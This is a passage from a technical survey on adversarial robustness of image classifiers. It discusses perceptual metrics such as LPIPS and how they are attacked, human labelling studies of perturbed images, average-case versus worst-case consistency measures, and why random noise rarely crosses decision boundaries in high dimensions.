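Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, obtained certificates under LPIPS with a different kind of classifier, which stores learned reference points, called prototypes, for each class and gives an image the class of the nearest one. Suppose the nearest prototype of the correct class is at distance a, and the nearest of any other class is at distance b. A change of LPIPS size r can increase a and reduce b by at most r each, so the predicted class cannot change while r is below (b − a)/2. On CIFAR-10, their certified accuracy was higher than the accuracy under attack that Laidlaw and colleagues had reported. These certificates are proofs about LPIPS distance, so they apply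 to human perception only where the two agree.

### Attacks on the metric itself

LPIPS is computed by a neural network, so it is itself vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for changes of at most 0.05 per pixel value (about 13/255) that make the LPIPS distance as large as possible. For nearly all the photographs they tried, the distance rose above 0.5, the level at which people can see a difference, according to their reading of Laidlaw and colleagues' results. Yet they describe the changes as nearly imperceptible. An LPIPS ball can therefore exclude images that look almost the same as the original, just as a norm ball excludes the shifted picture.

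Other perceptual similarity metrics share this problem with LPIPS. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used 12,227 sets of a reference image and two distorted copies, where people had unanimously picked one copy as closer to the reference. They altered that copy until a metric ranked it as farther from the reference than the other copy. Every metric they studied was vulnerable, including traditional ones that use no neural network.

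Ghazanfari and colleagues retrained LPIPS on attacked images and named the result R-LPIPS. The accuracy of Laidlaw and colleagues' LPIPS-trained network fell from 9.8% to 0.2% when they limited attacks with R-LPIPS instead of LPIPS. They set the limit at 0.5 for both metrics, but R-LPIPS gives much smaller distances for the same pixel changes. The R-LPIPS limit may therefore allow larger changes, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

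Newer metrics resist attack better. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained the image network of CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, using ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. Their metric measures the distance between two images by the angle between the vectors that this network computes for them. In the tests below, a metric picks which of two candidate images is closer to a reference image, and the attacker may change the reference by up to 4/255. The entries give the percentage of choices that agree with people's. NIGHTS contains synthetic images that differ in, for example, pose, colour and number of objects, while BAPPS contains small patches of photographs with various distortions. DreamSim is a leading metric with no defence against attack, and LipSim is a variant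 of it designed to provide robustness certificates.

| Metric | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| LipSim (most robust version) | 85.1 | 32.8 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0 | 87.2 | 74.7 | 29.2 |

Under attack, the robust metric loses little accuracy on NIGHTS. On BAPPS, whose distortions are closer to an attacker's changes to an image, its accuracy falls below the 50% expected from random guessing.

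In *BiRQA*, Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026) trained an image-quality metric on attacked images and unaltered "anchor" images whose quality it already predicted well. Training penalised the metric if an attack moved an image's score past the scores of anchors that people had rated just better or just worse. Under attacks not included in training, this raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.30–0.57 to 0.60–0.84.

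Developers have trained and tested these perceptual metrics for robustness mainly within norm balls, assuming that people can barely see such small changes, if at all. Perceptual metrics were meant to remove the need for that assumption. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures of image quality because no single metric is trustworthy. It notes that individual measures can disagree and that attackers can optimise against them.

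### Whether people keep the original label

People may notice changes much smaller than those that would alter the label they give. In a survey of 330 people, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used a change of 8/255 as its introductory example of a "highly perturbed" image. In Tramèr and colleagues' examples on photographs, the changes that misled people were all larger than 8/255.

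Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether CIFAR-10 images perturbed by up to 8/255 still show their original class. They collected the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that the leading network on RobustBench, with 73.71% robust accuracy, mislabelled under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions. The researchers counted an image as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. In the rest, the original object was no longer clear.

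If people labelled all the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The researchers had separately extrapolated from many training runs that networks' accuracy would level off near 90%, regardless of computing power. The agreement between the two figures is suggestive, but the three people were members of the research team, and they mislabelled some of the images even without the attack. The study does establish that 8/255 is not a safe radius for every CIFAR-10 image. Most of the network's failures are still on valid images, since removing the invalid ones raises its robust accuracy only to 79.49%.

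*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared changes of equal ℓ2 length on larger photographs. The length was at most 30, or about 20/255 per value if spread evenly over the image. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories. Changes computed with an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. When the changes were computed with an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. These changes could also steer people towards a chosen category 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Whether a change of this length alters what people see therefore depends on its direction, which a norm does not measure.

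Bartoldson and colleagues also attacked a robust network. A plausible explanation for both results is that robust networks rely more on features that people use, so an attacker has to alter those features to fool the network. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports an anecdotal case in which a lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain after changes of 8/255, the same mistakes the attacked model had made.

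People can also give an image the same label after it has visibly changed. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026), annotators looked at 5,400 generated images in which the attack worked through a "carrier" accompanying the main subject, and over 99.7% of their answers named the original subject. Such attacks are a security problem, but a definition that covers only look-alike inputs excludes them.

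### Whether small changes sway people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that adversarial changes affect people who see an image only briefly. They computed changes of 32/255 that fooled ten networks at once, and showed the altered images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds. People made more mistakes on these images than on images with the same change flipped upside down, so the loss of image quality alone does not explain the effect. In another test, where neither available answer was correct, people chose the attacker's class more often than chance. With unlimited time, people generally gave the original label.

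Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used changes from 2/255 to 16/255. In one experiment, participants saw two versions of the same picture, altered towards different classes, and picked the one that looked more like a cat, for example, even when the picture showed something else. At 2/255 they chose the version altered towards the named class 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A network that had not been used to compute the changes did so 85.3% of the time. When participants labelled single images instead, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255.

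People thus give nearly consistent labels, though their finer judgements shift slightly in the direction of the attack. Networks shift much further. Researchers still dispute how much people and networks have in common. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that their agreement on adversarial images dropped to near chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and possible answers. Borji objects that the effects on time-limited viewers are small and need further controls. Veerabadran and colleagues ran several such controls and still found an effect, though a small one.

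### From dog to cat in invisible steps

The common definition of robustness would be flawed even with a perfect perceptual metric if it required consistent outputs for every pair of images that look alike.

1. A series of images leads from a clear picture of a dog to a clear picture of a cat, and a person cannot tell any image in it from the next.
2. The model gives the same label to any two images that a person cannot tell apart.
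3. The first image therefore has the same label as the second, the second the same as the third, and so on to the last.
4. The correct labels of the first and last images differ, so the model is wrong about at least one of them.

Premise 1 is easy to satisfy. Fading the dog into the cat in 255 equal steps changes no pixel value by more than 1/255 per step, the finest difference that an ordinary image file can store. *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making* (2015) points out that whether such a series exists depends on how one defines "same" and "different". The common definition concerns images that look alike to a person. People's choices could still differ very slightly between neighbouring images, as they did at 2/255 in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiment, but a bias that appears only across hundreds of participants does not make two images look different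 to any one of them.

This chain argument is a version of the sorites paradox, in which a heap of sand loses one grain at a time and never seems to stop being a heap. *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox* (2026) describes the core of the paradox as a change from one quality to another "without crossing any boundary". Izza and Marques-Silva make a similar point for norm balls by proving that no classifier with two answers is robust everywhere. The argument works for any notion of similarity that allows such a series of small steps, so a better metric does not avoid it.

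People do not satisfy premise 2 either. Someone who has to call each picture in the series a dog or a cat will say "dog" at the start and "cat" at the end, so their answer must change between two pictures that look the same. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) points out that definitions that limit only the distance between two inputs rely on an unstated assumption that similar inputs almost always have the same human label. Its own definition also requires the two inputs to have the same human label, so a model may change its label where people change theirs.

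Most researchers avoid the contradiction by requiring consistency only around real data. The half-faded pictures are not real photographs, so the model is allowed to switch from dog to cat among them. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives such images a third true label, "nonrelevant", and counts an altered image as adversarial only if it keeps the original's relevant class. If every real dog picture is more than 2ε from every real cat picture, their balls never overlap, and a model can be consistent on all of them. The location of the switch still matters, and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) argues that a linear classifier is free of adversarial examples only if its boundary lies exactly midway between the classes. Real images can also lie close to another class. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, the balls around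 roughly 280 of 10,000 test images contained a picture that most participants assigned to another class.

Abstention lets the model answer "unsure" partway through the series. If "unsure" counts as just another label, the model still breaks the requirement when it switches from "dog" to "unsure". The requirement must therefore be weaker. Leino and colleagues' definition forbids only changes from one class to another, so an attacker can still make the model abstain on some inputs but cannot change its answer from "dog" to "cat".

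Adding a middle category to an ordinary network does not achieve this. Croce and colleagues classified images as safe, unsafe or in between by finding the most similar labelled image. After attacks of 8/255 on unsafe images, the ordinary CLIP metric classified 89.0% of them as safe and 6.8% as in between. A robust version of CLIP classified 18.6% as safe and 75.0% as unsafe.

The contradiction also disappears if only the model's scores have to be consistent, and not its labels. The model's probability for "dog" can fall from 1 to 0 over the 255 steps by about 0.004 per step, so neighbouring images get nearly the same output and both ends get the right one. Turning probabilities into labels still requires a cut-off, and *Classificatory Sorites* argues that any such deterministic rule involves an arbitrary choice. But that choice affects only images on which the model is almost evenly divided.

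This requirement would be enough to prevent adversarial examples for clear photographs. Any change of 8/255 is eight steps of 1/255, so if each step changes a probability by at most 0.004, the whole attack can change it by only about 0.03. Ordinary networks are far from meeting this requirement. For example, the probability of "fox" jumped between Zheng and colleagues' two video frames.

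## Average-case, worst-case and intermediate measures of consistency

Network A in the 2013 experiment withstood random noise but not adversarial changes, so it scores highly on a measure that averages over perturbations and zero on a measure that counts only the worst one.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, define the average-case measure at a single input. Let t be the class that a network predicts for x, and let δ be noise drawn from a stated distribution. Average-case consistency at x is

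p(x) = Pr [ the network predicts t for x + δ ].

Worst-case consistency at x is the same as local robustness, so no perturbation in the ball may change the answer. If the noise stays inside the ball and can land anywhere in it, this amounts to requiring that p(x) equal 1. Suppose 99% of the ball around one input keeps the original answer, but only 1% of the ball around another does. Neither input is worst-case consistent, although a single random perturbation will almost certainly keep the first answer and change the second. The comparison requires bounded noise because Gaussian noise has no maximum size, which puts p(x) below 1 for practically any classifier that gives more than one answer.

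Even p(x) = 1 does not quite guarantee consistency for every perturbation, because failures can still occur on a set of measure zero. A random draw has probability 0 of landing in such a set, which could be a single point or a line inside a ball of 3,072 dimensions. This exception matters little for ordinary neural networks because their scores are continuous. If a wrong class has a strictly higher score at one point, it also has a higher score at all points close enough to it, and those points fill a positive volume. Only exact ties can therefore have measure zero. In practice, however, the probability of failure can be positive but far too small for random sampling to detect.

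### What common robustness tests measure

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced two widely used tests built from ImageNet photographs. One of them, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. A classifier's corruption error for each kind is the sum of its error rates at the five levels divided by the same sum for AlexNet. The mean corruption error is the average of these 15 ratios, expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100, and lower scores are better.

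This score compares answers with the true label, so it reflects ordinary accuracy as well as consistency. The standard network ResNet-50 scored 76.7, clearly better than AlexNet, but corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than it reduced AlexNet's. ResNet-50 scored 105.0 when Hendrycks and Dietterich first subtracted each network's error on unaltered images. The test also includes corrupted images that do not look like the originals. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity because corruption at that level often hides the object.

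ImageNet-P is closer to the common definition of robustness. It consists of sequences of more than 30 frames in which a photograph changes gradually, for example by sliding one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs with different predicted classes. For sequences of random noise, each frame is compared with the original photograph instead. The flip rate is the flip probability divided by AlexNet's. When photographs slowly changed in scale, the small network ResNet-18 changed its prediction between 15.6% of neighbouring frames. A classifier that always predicts the same class gets a perfect score on flip probability, as it does on other measures of prediction change.

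Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, replaced artificial changes with neighbouring video frames. They chose one frame from each video and up to ten frames on either side, a span of about 0.3 seconds each way. Four reviewers checked the pairs and discarded about a fifth of them, because the frames did not look alike or had the wrong label. This left 3,139 chosen frames with a median of 20 similar neighbours each. A classifier gets credit for a video only if it labels all the similar frames correctly, so this is a worst-case measure over a small set of natural changes. (Tests on text can take the worst case over a set of rewordings in the same way.)

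Median accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on one collection of videos and by 10 on the other, compared with accuracy on the chosen frames alone. The best network on the first collection fell from 84.8% to 70.2%. These drops depend on how many frames the test includes. A network with a 1% chance of failing on each frame, independently of the others, would fail on at least one frame in 18% of sets of 20 frames.

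Current models do much better on ImageNet-C. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a mean corruption error of 19.6 for the model of that name, which learned from unlabeled images and had a simple classifier trained on top, compared with 22.7 for PEcore, 24.1 for DINOv2 and 30.0 for SigLIP 2. Accuracy on unaltered photographs does not explain this order, since SigLIP 2 scored 89.1% and DINOv3 88.4%. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise cites a benchmark of models that handle both images and text, on which accuracy and robustness to corruption were only weakly correlated. In 2019, by contrast, Hendrycks and Dietterich attributed most of the progress on corrupted images to better overall accuracy.

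Smaller models still make many errors on severely corrupted images. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested two small networks on newer sets of corruptions at the highest severity. The networks averaged 50.3% and 47.3% accuracy on ImageNet-C-bar, and 42.2% and 41.5% on ImageNet-3DCC, which includes effects such as bit errors. Both networks merged or discarded parts of each image to reduce computation, which may have lowered their scores.

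Other tests need no labels. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) compares the vectors that CLIP and DINOv2 compute for an image before and after a change such as JPEG compression.

### Measures between the average and the worst case

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, connect the two extremes with a power mean of the loss. One raises the loss at each perturbed input to the power q, averages over the perturbations, and takes the q-th root:

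( E [ L(x + δ)^q ] )^(1/q).

At q = 1 this is the average loss. Larger values of q give more weight to high-loss perturbations, and as q grows the measure approaches the maximum loss.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely perturbations. One fails with a loss of 1, and the rest have a loss of 0. The average of the q-th powers of the losses is 0.001 for every q, so the power mean is 0.001^(1/q). It equals 0.001 at q = 1, about 0.5 at q = 10 and about 0.93 at q = 100, and it tends to 1 as q increases.

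Rice and colleagues estimated power means for CIFAR-10 networks over an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.03, which is close to 8/255. The last column gives the average loss that an attack found.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| On random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

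The adversarially trained network has the highest loss on average, but by q = 100 it has the lowest. Its loss hardly varies across most of the ball, while rare perturbations give the other two networks very high losses. The ordinary network's loss at q = 1,000 is still far from its worst case. Either the highest losses occur in a tiny share of the ball, or the estimate misses some of them.

A drawback of this measure is that q has no clear interpretation. A power mean of 0.5 at q = 10 can come from one serious failure in 1,000, as above, or from a loss of 0.5 at every perturbation. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) objects that q has no clear relationship to the robustness of the resulting classifier, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the objection.

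Robey and colleagues instead set a tolerance ρ for the share of perturbations that may fail. With h for the classifier's prediction and c(x) for the true label of x, the classifier fails at x if

Pr [ h(x + δ) ≠ c(x) ] > ρ.

In the example with 1,000 perturbations, the failure probability is 0.001, so the classifier passes if ρ is 0.01 and fails if ρ is 0.0005. For a general loss, the corresponding quantity is the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction ρ of the perturbations. At ρ = 0, this is the maximum loss, ignoring sets of perturbations of measure zero.

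This quantity is hard to minimise directly, so Robey and colleagues train on an upper bound, the average loss over the worst share ρ of perturbations. They estimate this bound by drawing random perturbations of each image. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, as percentages of test images, for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and noise drawn uniformly from the ball.

| Training | Correct when unaltered | Correct on at least 99% of perturbations | Correct under attack |
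|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| With a tolerance ρ | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

Training with a tolerance gave the best result on the measure it was designed for and barely lowered accuracy on unaltered images, but it gave no protection against attack. Adversarial training improved both measures of robustness but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by ten points.

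Robey and colleagues also proved that allowing rare failures can remove most of the loss in accuracy. They considered two classes whose inputs follow bell-shaped distributions in d dimensions, separated by a classifier with a flat boundary. For any fixed ρ above 0 and up to ½, the lowest achievable error under their measure exceeds the best ordinary error by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. At ρ = 0, the gap need not shrink. In this setting, nearly all the loss comes from a vanishingly small share of perturbations, which are also the ones an attacker would look for.

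### Estimating failures that sampling misses

The simplest way to estimate p(x) is to draw many noisy copies of x and count how often the answer stays the same. This works poorly for rare failures. If one perturbation in a million fails, 10,000 random draws will find no failure 99% of the time. A run of n draws without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure probability is below about 3/n. According to *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021), aviation regulators want failures classed as extremely improbable to occur less than once in a billion operating hours. Showing by counting that an input's failure probability is below one in a billion would take about three billion draws around that input.

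Importance sampling reduces the number of draws needed by concentrating them where failures are likely. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, propose computing a region that is certain to contain all the failures, then sampling inside it and weighting each draw to correct for the concentration. However, Levy and Katz warn that a few draws with large weights can badly distort the resulting estimate.

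Rice and colleagues used a related method, called path sampling, to estimate their power means. It starts with ordinary random perturbations and follows the gradient gradually towards those with a high loss. The estimate is the geometric mean of the losses along the way. At q = 1,000, plain sampling with 500 draws gave an estimate of 1.216 for the ordinary network's power mean, while path sampling gave 4.991. The path sampling estimate is better because plain sampling rarely reaches the high-loss perturbations that dominate the power mean.

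Levy and Katz estimate the probability that a random perturbation causes a failure by extrapolating from perturbations that do not. They perturb an image at random many times, record the highest probability that the network gives to any wrong class each time, and fit a normal curve to the results. They count a perturbation as a failure only if a wrong class gets more than 60%, because a low-confidence output could trigger a warning to the operator instead. For one CIFAR-10 image, the recorded probabilities had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold was therefore about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a failure probability of about 4%.

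Fewer than 13% of the test images produced a normal curve without adjustment. For the others, Levy and Katz transform the probabilities with a power function and test the fit again. They say this test guarantees sound results, but that claim is too strong. A failure probability of one in a billion corresponds to six standard deviations from the mean, and a few hundred samples contain almost no evidence about the shape of the curve that far out.

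Han and colleagues use the network's slopes to estimate p(x) with far fewer samples. Suppose there are two classes with a flat decision boundary at distance D from x, and the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction. The answer then stays the same with probability Φ(D/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If D is four times σ, about three perturbations in 100,000 change the answer, and one can calculate this rate without observing any such change.

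Real boundaries are curved, so the method fits a flat approximation to each one. It averages the score differences and their slopes over a few noisy copies of x, which makes the approximation fit the noisy neighbourhood better than one based on the slope at x alone. With more than two classes, it calculates the probability of staying on the right side of all the boundaries at once, so noise that crosses two of them does not count twice. Five noisy copies were enough for the estimate to settle, compared with about 10,000 for plain sampling. For 50 CIFAR-10 images, this cut computing time from 1 hour 41 minutes to 41 seconds.

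The estimates were most accurate for small amounts of noise and for networks trained to have gentle slopes. But Han and colleagues judged accuracy against 10,000 plain samples per image, which are too few to confirm failure probabilities far below one in 10,000, where the method would be most useful.

### Which measure fits which use

Average-case consistency is the natural choice for ordinary noise, such as that from a dim camera sensor or image compression, because it predicts how often a system will change its answer in use. Mangal and colleagues argue that a failure on a highly unlikely input may be acceptable when nobody is trying to cause errors. The average-case measure can also help developers find where a system is least consistent. Han and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network was much more consistent on frogs than on airplanes, and that the least consistent images tended to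 show objects close in colour to their background. The network's confidence was a poor substitute for p(x).

All such figures depend on the choice of noise. Levy and Katz give scratches on a camera lens as an example of a natural perturbation, but by default they sample perturbed images uniformly from an ℓ∞ ball, which changes each pixel independently. A scratch changes a connected group of pixels, often by a large amount, so the failure rate with a scratched lens may differ greatly from the rate under independent noise.

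Assessing the risk of rare accidents requires an estimate of the failure probability and of the number of times the system will run. At one failure per million inputs, a system that processes ten million inputs a day will fail about ten times a day. Robey and colleagues' tolerance, ρ, suits this purpose if it is small enough. At their strictest reported setting, 1%, an image can pass even if one perturbation in 100 causes an error, which is far too lenient for an aircraft. Power means can help compare networks, but they do not give an expected number of accidents.

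A low failure rate offers little protection against a deliberate adversary. An attacker guessing at random would need about a million attempts, on average, to find a failure with probability one in a million, but the geometry of high-dimensional space lets an attacker who can compute gradients find one in a few steps. Han and colleagues acknowledge that p(x) leaves out the search method, which also affects how hard a failure is to find. The network trained with a tolerance ρ was correct on at least 99% of perturbations for 88.55% of images, but it classified only 0.71% of images correctly under attack.

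Another advantage of worst-case consistency is that it requires no assumption about the noise distribution inside the ball. If no perturbation in the ball changes the answer, the answer stays the same under any such distribution. This guarantee does not cover changes outside the ball, such as heavy fog or a one-pixel shift of the whole image. In Shankar and colleagues' video test, an adversarially trained network lost 12.4 points of accuracy between the chosen frame and the worst neighbour, compared with 15.0 for ordinary networks. But it was less accurate to begin with, and labelled all the similar frames correctly for only 40.8% of videos, compared with 52.5% for ordinary networks.

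Improving one kind of consistency can also weaken the other. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) changed how strongly individual units in a network specialise in particular classes. Discouraging specialisation raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17% on a smaller version of ImageNet-C, but made the network more vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence that attackers had already defeated still reduced the flip probability by 41% on a smaller version of ImageNet-P. High average-case consistency can support a worst-case guarantee, but only for a different classifier that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of each input.

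## Why random perturbations rarely find adversarial examples

A network's classification of an image can stay the same under nearly every random perturbation but change under a much smaller adversarial one. Much of this difference comes from high-dimensional geometry, and it arises even when the classifier's decision boundary is flat.

### The calculation for a flat boundary

Suppose an image x lies at distance ε from a flat decision boundary in a space of d dimensions. The smallest adversarial change is a step of length ε straight towards the boundary. Let n be the unit vector in that direction. Now add Gaussian noise δ with standard deviation σ in each pixel value. The image crosses the boundary only if the noise moves it by more than ε in direction n. Movement perpendicular to n is parallel to the boundary, so it has no effect on whether the image crosses.

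The distance moved in direction n is n₁δ₁ + n₂δ₂ + … + n_dδ_d. This is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is normal too, and its variance is σ²(n₁² + … + n_d²) = σ². Its standard deviation is therefore σ, however many dimensions there are, and

Pr [ the noise crosses the boundary ] = Φ(−ε/σ),

where Φ is the same normal probability as in Han and colleagues' method.

The length of the noise, by contrast, grows with the number of dimensions. Its square is the sum of d squared changes, each σ² on average, so the typical length is σ√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072 and σ = 0.1, the length is about 5.54 and rarely differs by more than 0.2. Yet the noise typically moves the image only about 0.1 towards or away from the boundary.

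Noise of typical length L has σ = L/√d, so it crosses the decision boundary with probability Φ(−√d × ε/L). For d = 3,072, √d is about 55.4, so noise as long as the smallest adversarial change (L = ε) crosses only if a normal variable falls at least 55.4 standard deviations below its mean. The table gives the probabilities for longer noise.

| Length of the noise, as a multiple of ε | Chance that one draw crosses |
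|---|---|
| 1 | about 10^−669 |
| 2 | about 10^−169 |
| 5 | about 7 × 10^−29 |
| 10 | about 1.5 × 10^−8 |
| 24 | about 1% |
| 55 | about 16% |

A tester would need about 67 million draws to expect one failure from noise ten times as long as the smallest adversarial change, but only 100 draws if the noise is 24 times as long. The same formula explains most of the contrast that Szegedy and colleagues found on MNIST, where d is 784. Noise as long as the distance to a flat boundary would cross it with a probability of about 10^−172. The few extra errors that their noise caused presumably came from digits much closer to the boundary than average.

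### The same gap from the attacker's side

Suppose the difference between two class scores is a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. To increase the difference, an attacker who can change each value by 8/255 raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. Each change adds 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.00031, to the difference, for a total of about 0.96.

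If coin tosses decide which pixel values go up and which go down, most of the contributions cancel, and the total is typically √3,072 × 0.00031, or about 0.017. The attacker's perturbation has the same ℓ∞ length, 8/255, and the same ℓ2 length, 1.74, but it moves the scores about 55 times as far, which is easily enough to change the answer when the margin is 0.5. To change it, random choices would have to match the attacker's on more than three quarters of the pixel values, which has a probability below 10^−166. The attacker gets all the signs from one gradient computation. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this kind of sum.

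The factor of 55 depends on how evenly the weights are spread. The attacker moves the score in proportion to the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, while random signs move it in proportion to the square root of the sum of their squares. If only one weight differed from zero, the two would be equal, and a random sign would match the attack half the time. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved a general version of this result in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. For a flat boundary facing in a random direction, the factor stays close to √d for noise drawn uniformly from an ℓ∞ ball. They tested their formula on VGG-19, a standard ImageNet network, and it closely matched the size of noise at which 1.5% of noisy copies changed class. The formula also predicted that rounding errors, which act much like random noise, would do little harm. Most photographs kept their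 label when stored at only 3-bit precision, despite obvious distortion.

The attack's advantage over random noise shrinks or disappears if the noise is not independent from pixel to pixel and varies mostly along the direction that leads to the boundary. Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to the nearly white pixels of each photograph. The network withstood it about as well as their formula predicted, except on some photographs with many white pixels, where it withstood even more. They suggest this is because white pixels often belong to the background, so changes to them are not random with respect to the class.

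### Curved boundaries and partly random changes

The calculation so far depends on the boundary being flat. If the region where a network gives the right answer were a ball of radius ε centred on the image, adding noise slightly longer than ε would almost always move the image outside it, and random noise would be as effective as an attack. Real boundaries lie between these two cases.

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) worked out how much curvature the result can tolerate. They also considered changes that are partly random and partly adversarial. Nature first picks m random directions, and the attacker then finds the smallest change that combines only those directions. With m = 1, the attacker can only move back and forth along one random line. With m = d, the attacker is unrestricted. For a flat boundary, the smallest successful change is about

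√(d/m) × ε

with high probability. When m is large, the estimate is accurate; for a single random line, the constants around it are loose. An attacker who controls just 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times the minimum, which may still be hard to see in a large photograph.

To extend this to curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues first defined curvature. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they took the largest ball that touches the boundary there and otherwise stays on one side of it. The curvature is 1 divided by the smallest radius among these balls, so a flat boundary has curvature 0. They proved that the √(d/m) rule still holds, up to constants, if the curvature is small enough. This condition is strict, because with m at 1% of d, the smallest ball must have a radius at least 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary, and smaller values of m require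 even flatter boundaries.

They then tested the formula on four networks, using 1,000 images for each. The table gives the average length of the change they found, divided by the length the formula predicts.

| Network and data | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
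| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

The agreement is within about 10% throughout. Fawzi and colleagues took this as evidence that the boundaries are nearly flat. Two-dimensional slices through image space supported this, showing little bending except at corners where the boundaries of two different classes meet, which the condition allows. But each slice shows only two of thousands of dimensions, and they did not measure the curvature that their theorem uses. The measurements also stop at m = d/100, which is about 31 directions on CIFAR-10 and more on ImageNet, so they do not cover the case of one random direction (m = 1).

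The directions need not be random for the attack to work. Fawzi and colleagues also restricted a perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", placed at various positions and sizes in a photograph. The altered photograph was indistinguishable from the original, but the network classified it as a pineapple.

### What 2,000 random draws found

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared adversarial and random changes image by image in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems, such as airplane against cat, and trained a small network on each. Their summary figures are medians over nine of these problems. The typical network labelled 95.8% of test images correctly.

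For each correctly labelled image, they computed the gradient of the loss and moved the image in that direction, trying 256 lengths up to an ℓ2 length of 5. About 90% of the test images changed class at some length, and the shortest such length was the image's attack length. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the attack length. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so almost every draw was about as long as the radius. They counted an image as flipped if any of the 2,000 draws changed its class.

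The last two columns of the table were calculated from the flat-boundary formula and are not from the paper. The third column gives the share of images that should flip if the attack length were the true distance to a flat boundary. The last column gives the true distance, as a fraction of the attack length, at which an image would have a 50% chance of flipping.

| Radius, as a multiple of the attack length | Attackable images flipped | Flat-boundary prediction | Distance for an even chance |
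|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17% | practically 0% | 12% |
| 5 | 2.57% | practically 0% | 31% |
| 10 | 40.57% | about 0.003% | 61% |

The experiment confirms the main point, since noise twice as long as a successful attack almost never changed an answer in 2,000 tries. However, the figure at ten times the attack length is more than 10,000 times the prediction. The approximation of treating the draws as Gaussian cannot be the reason. Sutton and colleagues proved that a draw from a ball of radius r crosses a flat boundary at distance ε with a probability of at most

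½ (1 − ε²/r²)^(d/2).

For r = 10ε this is about 10^−7, which allows at most 0.02% of images to flip in 2,000 draws.

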